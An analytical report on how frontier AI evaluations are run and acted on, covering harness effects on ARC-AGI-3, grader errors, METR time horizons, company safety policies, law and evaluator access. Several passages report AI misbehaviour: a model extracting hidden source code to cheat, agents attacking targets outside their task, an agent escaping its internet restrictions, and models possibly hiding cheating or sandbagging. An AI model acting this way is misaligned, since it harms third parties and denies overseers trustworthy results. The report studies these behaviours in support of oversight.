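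The rate also depends on who writes the attacks. Gray Swan, which collects attacks through public competitions, lists 4,508 participants alongside its November 2026 contest, of whom 1,179 broke a model at least once. Across all participants, 157,308 of 5.7 million messages succeeded, or 2.8%. That average includes the many people who never succeeded, so it probably understates what a skilled attacker could do.

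An agent that ignored everything it read would resist every injection, but it would be useless. Models can also be too suspicious. In the comparison by Hsu and Arnesen described earlier, models did worst at respecting a genuine warning when they thought the test was about planted instructions. A scorecard should therefore report the hijack rate alongside the share of tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack.

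### How a harness added 36 points

ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into unfamiliar turn-based games and leaves it to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on whether the agent finishes and how many actions it takes compared with a human baseline.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published results for GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the difference between them.

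| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

At maximum effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter added 36 points and cut the cost by a third, from about $26,000 to about $17,000. Changing the effort setting moved the score by as much as 45 points under the Standard harness, but by only about three under the Provider Adapter. An evaluator who had tried only the Standard harness might have concluded that Astra needed a lot of reasoning to play these games, when it mostly needed a better memory.

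OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the message history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

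OpenAI concludes that evaluators should test models with the settings its products use. It has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's account of the cause. ARC Prize still wants to use the Standard harness for comparisons between companies, and thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with it. It now reports both results and labels each one on its leaderboard with the harness used.

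Labels matter because readers will compare the numbers they are given. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the site's launch coverage made this mistake.

A good harness can also hide differences between models. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16% officially. If this vendor's claim about its own product is right, Opus 5 and Astra, which are about 33 points apart on the Standard harness, are practically level with stronger ones. On a danger test, such a result would mean the official score had badly understated what someone could do with Opus 5 and freely available software.

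### Graders that make mistakes and models that cheat

Graders can pass wrong answers or fail correct ones. Zhu and colleagues (2025), who drew up a checklist for agent benchmarks, found graders that accepted empty or wrong answers. This can happen when a grader checks only the final state of a database. If the agent should refuse a customer's refund request, an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state and passes. OpenAI's audits in 2026 found broken tasks in two versions of SWE-bench, a widely used set of software repair tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

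Let s be an agent's true success rate, r the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and a the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

measured success = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a.

Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones. An agent that actually succeeds 40% of the time scores 48%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 83%. The score is too high for the weaker agent and too low for the stronger one, which shrinks the gap between them from 50 points to 35. Even an agent that always succeeds would score only 90%, unless it exploited the grader. Evaluators can catch some of these faults with little effort by running an agent that does nothing and examining every task it passes.

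Reward hacking is harder to deal with, because the agent looks for weaknesses in the test. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

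METR reports ability as a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Its estimate for Sol depended mostly on how it counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

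In an invented example, an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the evaluator discards the four cheating attempts. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so a few disputed runs can change the measured time horizon a lot.

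None of the three methods gives the right answer. Counting a copied hidden solution as a success overstates the agent's ability, because the agent has not shown that it could write one. Counting it as a failure may understate that ability, because the agent might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Discarding the attempts removes some of the most informative tasks. METR considered none of the figures robust, and relied mainly on scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. The best remedy is to fix the weakness and run the task again, though a capable model may then find another.

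### METR's longer tasks

In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The tasks in its new suite are more open-ended than those in the old one and would take people far longer. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

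The models did much worse at work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train models more easily on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so progress there may not carry over to choosing a research direction.

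These additions show why ability is becoming harder to measure. A program can check whether software runs faster, but people have to decide whether a new evaluation is useful, and they may disagree. Paying people to spend weeks on a task just to time it is also expensive, so evaluators have to estimate more of the human times that a horizon depends on.

Errors in those times affect the horizon more than the trend. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same, and so does the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow. The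 trend could still be biased if METR used stronger testers on harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

Tasks inside a company may also differ from those in a test suite. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: its original tasks were scored automatically, involved no other agents, seldom limited resources and rarely punished a mistake. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This suggests that their time horizon on this work, the task length at which they succeed half the time, is at most about four hours, or a tenth of a work week. Success also depended on the type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

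Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, agents manage tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference in speed would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. The exact multiples are uncertain because Naam took the METR-scale estimates from a general capability index, not from METR's own tests of those models. But his evidence is a good reason not to read "a work week" on METR's scale as a week of an employee's ordinary work.

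### Actions that nobody requested

A count of completed tasks leaves out what else the agent did. In AISI's July 2026 cyber challenge with live internet access, described earlier, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, none of which would show up in a solve rate. An unsanctioned action can also be an attempt to cheat. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that month seem to have been trying to learn how their test was scored.

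AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they trust) against targets outside its task, without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

The rate of completed attacks combines propensity and capability:

completed attacks = (share of runs in which the model tries) × (share of those tries that succeed).

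Sol's 6.3% could mean that it attempted the attack in 10% of runs and succeeded in 63% of those, or that it attempted the attack in 30% and succeeded in 21%. In the second case, Sol would attempt attacks about as often as Astra but with less skill, and a developer trying to reduce the danger would need to change its behaviour as much as Astra's. Evaluators should therefore report attempts as well as completed attacks.

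In OpenAI's test of blocked commands and its replays of staff coding tasks, described earlier, Astra misbehaved less often than Sol. AISI found the reverse. Both sets of results may be accurate. Most of OpenAI's staff tasks probably gave the models little reason to attack anyone, while AISI's challenge was a hacking exercise in which an attack outside the task could look like progress. A general claim that Astra stays within its instructions better than Sol would need support from both settings.

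Low rates of misbehaviour can worry evaluators too. METR took some comfort from Sol's open cheating because OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models showed far fewer such tendencies, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. Gray Swan's 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra could reflect better behaviour or cheating that is harder to spot. Evaluators would have to plant known cheating among the runs to measure how much their monitor catches.

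### Why reliability means succeeding every time

An attacker needs only one success in many attempts, but someone who relies on an agent needs it to work every time. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each of k independent tries, then

chance that every try succeeds = pᵏ.

| Success rate per try | All of 5 tries | All of 20 tries | All of 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
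| 80% | 33% | 1% | Under 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a horizon based on 50% success does not address reliability at all. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which has roughly the form

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵇ],

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about four hours, which fits b = 1. On the same curve, the model would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 10 minutes.

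That last figure is an extrapolation. METR has explained that it would be hard to measure because evaluators would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. The figure of 300 is consistent with the rule of three, under which 300 successes without a failure put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%.

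Staying within instructions calls for the same standard. At Gray Swan's measured rate of 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 similar tasks, if the tasks were independent. But 0.8% is an average over 25 scenarios. The average would be the same if the model cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others. Most users would then see no cheating, but those whose work resembled that scenario would see it often.

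Evaluators can separate these cases by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, an unbiased estimate of the chance that k tries all succeed is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With six successes in eight runs and k = 4, this gives 15/70, or 21%. Raising the observed 75% to the fourth power would give 32%, which is too optimistic on average with so few runs. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all the tasks. An agent that always solves four tasks out of five and never solves the fifth has a result of 80% however large k is, while one that succeeds 80% of the time on every task falls to 41% at k = 4.

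### Which configuration to report

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree partly because they want to know different things. Someone comparing two companies' models needs to test both with the same harness, and someone deciding whether to use a product needs results from its default settings. Someone evaluating the risk of misuse needs to test the model with the best harness a capable attacker could build or download.

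Evaluators could test part of the dispute by running several models on the same private tasks with a minimal common harness, with each developer's own harness, and with harnesses that outside engineers had improved using a fixed amount of time and money. If the models ranked in the same order each time, the common harness would be good enough for comparisons. If the order changed, a single ranking would be misleading, and the scorecard would have to give one for each harness. People who had not seen the automatic grades would check a random sample of passes and failures, so that differences between graders were not mistaken for differences between harnesses.

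Developers could find out which configuration best describes ordinary use by comparing each set of scores with later success on real work, sorted by type and length as in OpenAI's research data. OpenAI's case would be much stronger if scores from production settings best predicted that success for several companies' models. If scores from the common harness predicted it equally well, evaluators could keep the simpler test.

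Ordinary use can't establish what a model could do for attackers, because they choose their own tools. For misuse, the useful evidence is how far the outside engineers could raise the score and whether it was still rising when their time ran out. If a month's work raised a model's score on a dangerous task from 30% to 60%, with no sign of levelling off, the 30% would be the wrong figure to compare with a danger threshold, and the 60% would be only a lower bound on what the model could do.

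## Whether bad results change what companies do

Measuring a dangerous ability accurately can still achieve nothing if nobody acts on the result. *Audit Cards* (2025), which proposes a way to report the context of an evaluation, argues that audits work only if the tests behind them are rigorous and feed into decisions. The public evidence on those decisions is mainly one large count of outside findings and a few cases in which companies explained what they did.

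### What companies did about 179 serious findings

Stephen Casper and three colleagues wrote *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) for Harvard's Belfer Center. They collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these as adverse, meaning that a test had revealed a possible safety hazard, as defined in developers' own policies, in an identifiable model or company. Of those, 179 met criteria for significant risk set in advance by the researchers.

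The researchers found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). To count, a response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company had to document it publicly and credit the finding. The researchers also found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced government policy, but only one had led to binding action.

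The 86% is not the share of warnings that companies ignored. A company may fix a flaw quietly, or announce the fix without saying who found the flaw. It may also have a good reason for silence, since a description of a repaired weakness can help attackers look for the next one. If u is the share of the 154 findings on which companies acted without documenting it, then

share of findings acted on = (25 + 154u) / 179.

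The result is 14% if companies did nothing about the 154, 57% if they acted on half of them, and 100% if they acted on all of them. The study cannot show where in this range the true figure is. It also leaves out companies' own tests, which led to some of the most important decisions of 2026, and it ends before September, when OpenAI made two of those decisions.

The strict definition still suits the question of whether outside tests constrain companies. If a company fixed a flaw for its own reasons, the outside finding didn't cause the fix. And if a company says nothing, its customers can't tell whether the model was fixed.

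Casper and colleagues also compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend borrowing formal procedures from those sectors for gaining access, responding to a finding, fixing the problem, verifying the fix and following up. An overseer does not always need the power to give orders. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, can only make recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days by law to answer each one sent to the department and must give reasons for any refusal. A similar rule for AI would let a developer dispute a finding, but only in writing. The option to dispute matters because test methods are less settled in AI than in those older sectors.

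### OpenAI's decisions on two versions of Astra

OpenAI restricted its GPT-6 Astra model because of a capability rating. When the company rated the model Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, it limited access to Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported. The version it began releasing two days later refuses advanced cyber requests. In August, when it could not yet rule out the Critical level, OpenAI had already paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls.

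OpenAI gave something up under these restrictions, but it still had a product to sell. Most customers don't need a model that can break into hardened networks, and in November the company found vetted buyers for a specialised hacking model. The case is therefore good evidence that a threshold can determine who gets which abilities, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would obey a threshold that left it with nothing to release.

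GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test of that. OpenAI had planned to release it to the public in October but shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI did so even though the result concerned propensity, which the High and Critical thresholds in its published framework do not cover.

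The tests may not have been the only reason for the decision. On 20 September, about a week before the news, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got round its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. Managers would probably have worried more about a poor test result after this incident than a few months earlier. By November outside groups were testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the decision held back one version without ending work on the series.

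Outsiders could not have predicted the shelving or what would reverse it. Developers rarely say in advance which results would change their minds. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. None of the reports it examined gave concrete conditions that would have falsified the developer's conclusion about its model's abilities.

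### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. He argued that the world would be no safer if one careful company stopped while the rest continued. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A related exception in OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

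Kaplan's argument has some force, because a pause by one company might hand the lead to a less careful one. But Anthropic faced competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to stop is useful mainly when a company has strong reasons to continue. If every leading company makes its restraint depend on what its rivals do, a bad result may stop none of them, even if all would have preferred to stop together. Tech Trenches points out that investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion when it removed it, but does not claim one caused the other.

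The pledge's replacement is mostly a duty to report. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He considers its most important remaining promises to be risk reports every three to six months, a public roadmap of safety goals, and points at which senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto major advances in capability.

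Some of the roadmap goals are specific enough to check. In February 2026 Anthropic aimed to match or exceed, by January 2027, all the participants in its bug bounty programme at finding ways round its filters on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it built an automated system, compared it with bounties run between April and September, and marked the goal complete on 6 October. But Anthropic judged its own success, and missing such a goal would not oblige it to hold back a model.

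Anthropic's defenders can point to costly choices that no pledge required. In an exchange described in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei listed examples including the company's aggressive filtering of biology questions and its delay of Mythos. thezvi accepts that these choices were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The choices are evidence that Anthropic is sometimes willing to bear costs for safety, but outsiders can't tell from them which test result would make it do so again.

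### Whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold

One of Anthropic's remaining thresholds, the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress, became important in the second half of 2026. By the time it reaches that point, 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.)

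Anthropic's models had saturated most of its autonomy evaluations by February, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide that the models remained below its threshold for automated R&D, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated version of that threshold among the changes since the previous report.

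In the public version of that report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company considered this more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

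On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. It also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

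A companion assessment estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, on tasks with clear specifications. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. If the uncertainty is symmetrical on a ratio scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds two is a little under half. A company that has to act only when it is proven to have crossed that threshold could say it hadn't. Under the precautionary rule Anthropic applied to biology in 2025, the company would have to act because it couldn't rule out having crossed the threshold.

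The answer also depends on what counts towards the doubling. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The factor is about 2 if the whole speed-up counts, but only about 1.8 (1 + 0.8), which is below the threshold, if just AI's share does. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the policy and her colleagues' report and thought that the threshold "has already been crossed", according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

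Anthropic then changed its position, though not its verdict on any particular model. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, in a filing for its planned public share offering, it stated that the company had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the card is about a single model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

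METR's review may have influenced that decision, but the dates alone don't prove it. An earlier version of the filing had already warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. On the day METR published its review, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that the company would soon report where it stood against its policy. His post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic declared the threshold met although both it and METR considered the immediate risk low. This counts against a prediction in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* that a developer whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

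Within three weeks, Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It also held back the general release of some models until it could detect misuse better, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a more capable model and letting it help improve later ones.

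Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard before training. Mathur reports that he also called six weeks a substantial delay, because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely. Anthropic slowed down nine months after it gave up its promise to pause, but it chose how long the delay would last and the conditions for ending it.

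### What the law requires

Legislators have turned parts of these voluntary policies into legal duties. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Testing and reporting | What must follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models; fines possible since August 2026 | Developers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, and report serious incidents | Developers must reduce the risk, and the European Commission can require them to restrict or withdraw a model |
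| EU code of practice | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the Act | Signatories assess models against risk levels that they define themselves | Signatories promise not to proceed while the risk is unacceptable by their own criteria |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical incidents | Developers must follow their own framework or face fines of up to $1 million per violation |
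| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | Developers must follow their own framework |
| White House accord | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 | Six companies pledge to monitor their models and work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Nothing that a court could enforce |

The EU has the strongest powers, because the Commission can act against a model even if the developer considers it safe. The American state laws mainly hold developers to their own written frameworks. California lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a developer can withdraw a promise like Anthropic's pause pledge without breaking the law.

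A company can also leave its firmest promises out of the document that a regulator enforces. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, accuses Anthropic of creating, alongside its main policy, a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. If he is right, a regulator who fully enforced that framework still could not control some of the most important decisions.

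None of these measures sets a score above which a developer must stop. No law requires a developer to bring in outside evaluators, as NPR reported after the accord was signed, and the EU only recommends it. Illinois may be an exception, depending on the terms of its Senate Bill 315.

Congress is considering a broader proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which would turn the Californian and New York approach into federal law. thezvi writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill contains a new emergency shutdown power but doesn't require developers to reduce catastrophic risk below any set level. It would permanently override state laws, and if the responsible federal official chose not to enforce it, nobody else could. Amodei's proposed law would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, several times as long as the wait Anthropic is now testing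 on itself.

### A record that would show whether tests bind

Developers could make much of this dispute checkable by committing to decisions before they see the results. A developer would deposit with an outside body the result that would change its plans and the change it would make. After the test, it would add the result, its decision and the date, and an outsider would confirm that the change had taken place. The record would have to include good results as well as bad ones, since companies delay releases for many reasons. A simple measure of how far tests bind is then

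effect = share of bad results followed by a change − share of good results followed by the same change.

Suppose developers delayed a release after 12 of 20 bad results (60%) and after 10 of 50 good ones (20%). The effect of a bad result would be 40 percentage points. If the two shares were equal, the tests would probably not be influencing release dates. Cases in which a company lost revenue or its lead by making a change deserve separate attention, because fixes with little downside are weak evidence of what it would do under pressure.

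Auditors could also resolve the main uncertainty in the Belfer Center study without making sensitive repairs public. They would pick 50 of the 154 undocumented cases at random and check the companies' internal records in confidence. This would let them estimate the share of undocumented cases in which companies acted to within about 11 percentage points. If companies had acted in 40 of the 50 cases, they would have responded to about 83% of all the serious findings, and the main problem would be secrecy. If they had acted in only five, they would have responded to about 23%, and most of the warnings would have had no effect.

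Anthropic's decision in January on whether to begin training is an early chance to keep such a record. The company has said it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. If it first publishes the standards it must meet before training, and an outside evaluator reports whether it has met them, the public can see whether falling short extends the delay.

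## Who does the testing, and on what terms

An outside evaluator can confirm that a company has met its safety standards only if the company shares the evidence, allows enough time to study it and lets the evaluator publish the result. AI companies mostly set these terms themselves, and they choose the evaluators. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let some evaluators work inside the company, under very different rules about what they may see and publish.

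### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things a company can give or withhold: use of the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels, which they hope will clarify the EU code of practice's requirement that signatories give evaluators "appropriate" access.

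At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators have black-box access, which means they can send the model prompts and read its answers but can't look inside it. They still have more access than a customer does. They can read the model's written reasoning, switch off its filters, and test a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse. The company also tells them which dangerous topics its training data covered and what safeguards it uses. This level mainly reduces false negatives (dangerous abilities that a test misses) caused by refusals and filters.

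AL2 adds grey-box access, which reveals part of the model's workings. Evaluators can train the model further on their own data, which may bring out abilities that prompts alone don't. They can also see the probability the model gives to each possible next token, which helps them catch rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. With access to the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear:

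chance of the answer = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the probability of one token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This works only for wordings that the evaluator thinks to check. It is also harder for models that reason before they answer, because the probabilities depend on the reasoning too.

AL3 gives evaluators white-box access. They can examine and change the model's internal activity, train it towards any goal they choose, and read the company's full internal test reports. This gives them the best chance of detecting sandbagging or a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off). Experiments on open models support this claim, but in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

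Deeper access creates risks for the company. An evaluator could use token probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, or carry knowledge from one client to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and using temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. They judge that every frontier company could provide AL2 access today.

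Another approach is to base evaluators' access on the claim they are checking. AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, evaluators should have enough technical access to assess the specific characteristic they are testing. Depending on the test, that could include the system prompt, details of the training process, the company's own results and known weaknesses. If customers can retrain a model, for example, evaluators should be able to retrain it too. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters, according to AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Someone still has to decide how much access is enough, and a company may disagree with its evaluator.

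### What a week leaves out

Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues include that minimum even in AL1. Companies have often allowed far less time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, described earlier, lasted one week, about a quarter of the EU minimum. It probably allowed less than a quarter as much testing, because evaluators also need time to prepare. If they spend three days connecting their tools to a new model and checking the setup, a five-day test leaves two days for testing, while a 20-day test leaves 17. Evaluators with only a few days usually have to rely on tests they already have, and may be unable to repeat one that goes wrong.

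Some of SecureBio's problems came from GPT-5.5's trained refusals, so more time would not have solved them. A helpful-only version, which is part of AL1, would have removed much of this difficulty. When SecureBio later tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the launch version refused a DNA-screening task that the variant without refusals could usually do. An evaluator with only the launch version could have mistaken that refusal for a lack of ability.

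Longer tests can also delay a release. If the company changes the model while outsiders are still testing it, the results will describe a version nobody will use. A short repeat test on the final version would reduce this problem.

### Who pays the evaluators

Evaluators need money, computing power and continued access, and developers can supply all three. KSL reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from developers, but it does accept free tokens from them, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company that disliked METR's findings could therefore disrupt its other work by cutting off the tokens. So far, METR has published unwelcome findings anyway. In May 2026, it judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026).

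Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve, since no outsider can test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation.

Anthropic's partnership with the consultancy Accenture raises a different concern. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That would pay for far more staff than a small non-profit can afford. But Accenture also helps companies and governments adopt AI. If much of that work uses Anthropic's models, Accenture has a commercial reason to find them safe. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no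 settled system for funding independent evaluation.

OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is closer still. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI also says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's assessments. Mowshowitz concludes that the arrangement looks much like contract work. Such work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weak check on OpenAI's claims.

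Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The most important difference is that a regulator sends the examiners, and the bank can't choose them or ask them to leave.

### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, described earlier, came from a study it ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use.

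The estimate, about twice the earlier pace, rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared the rates at which that score rose in two periods:

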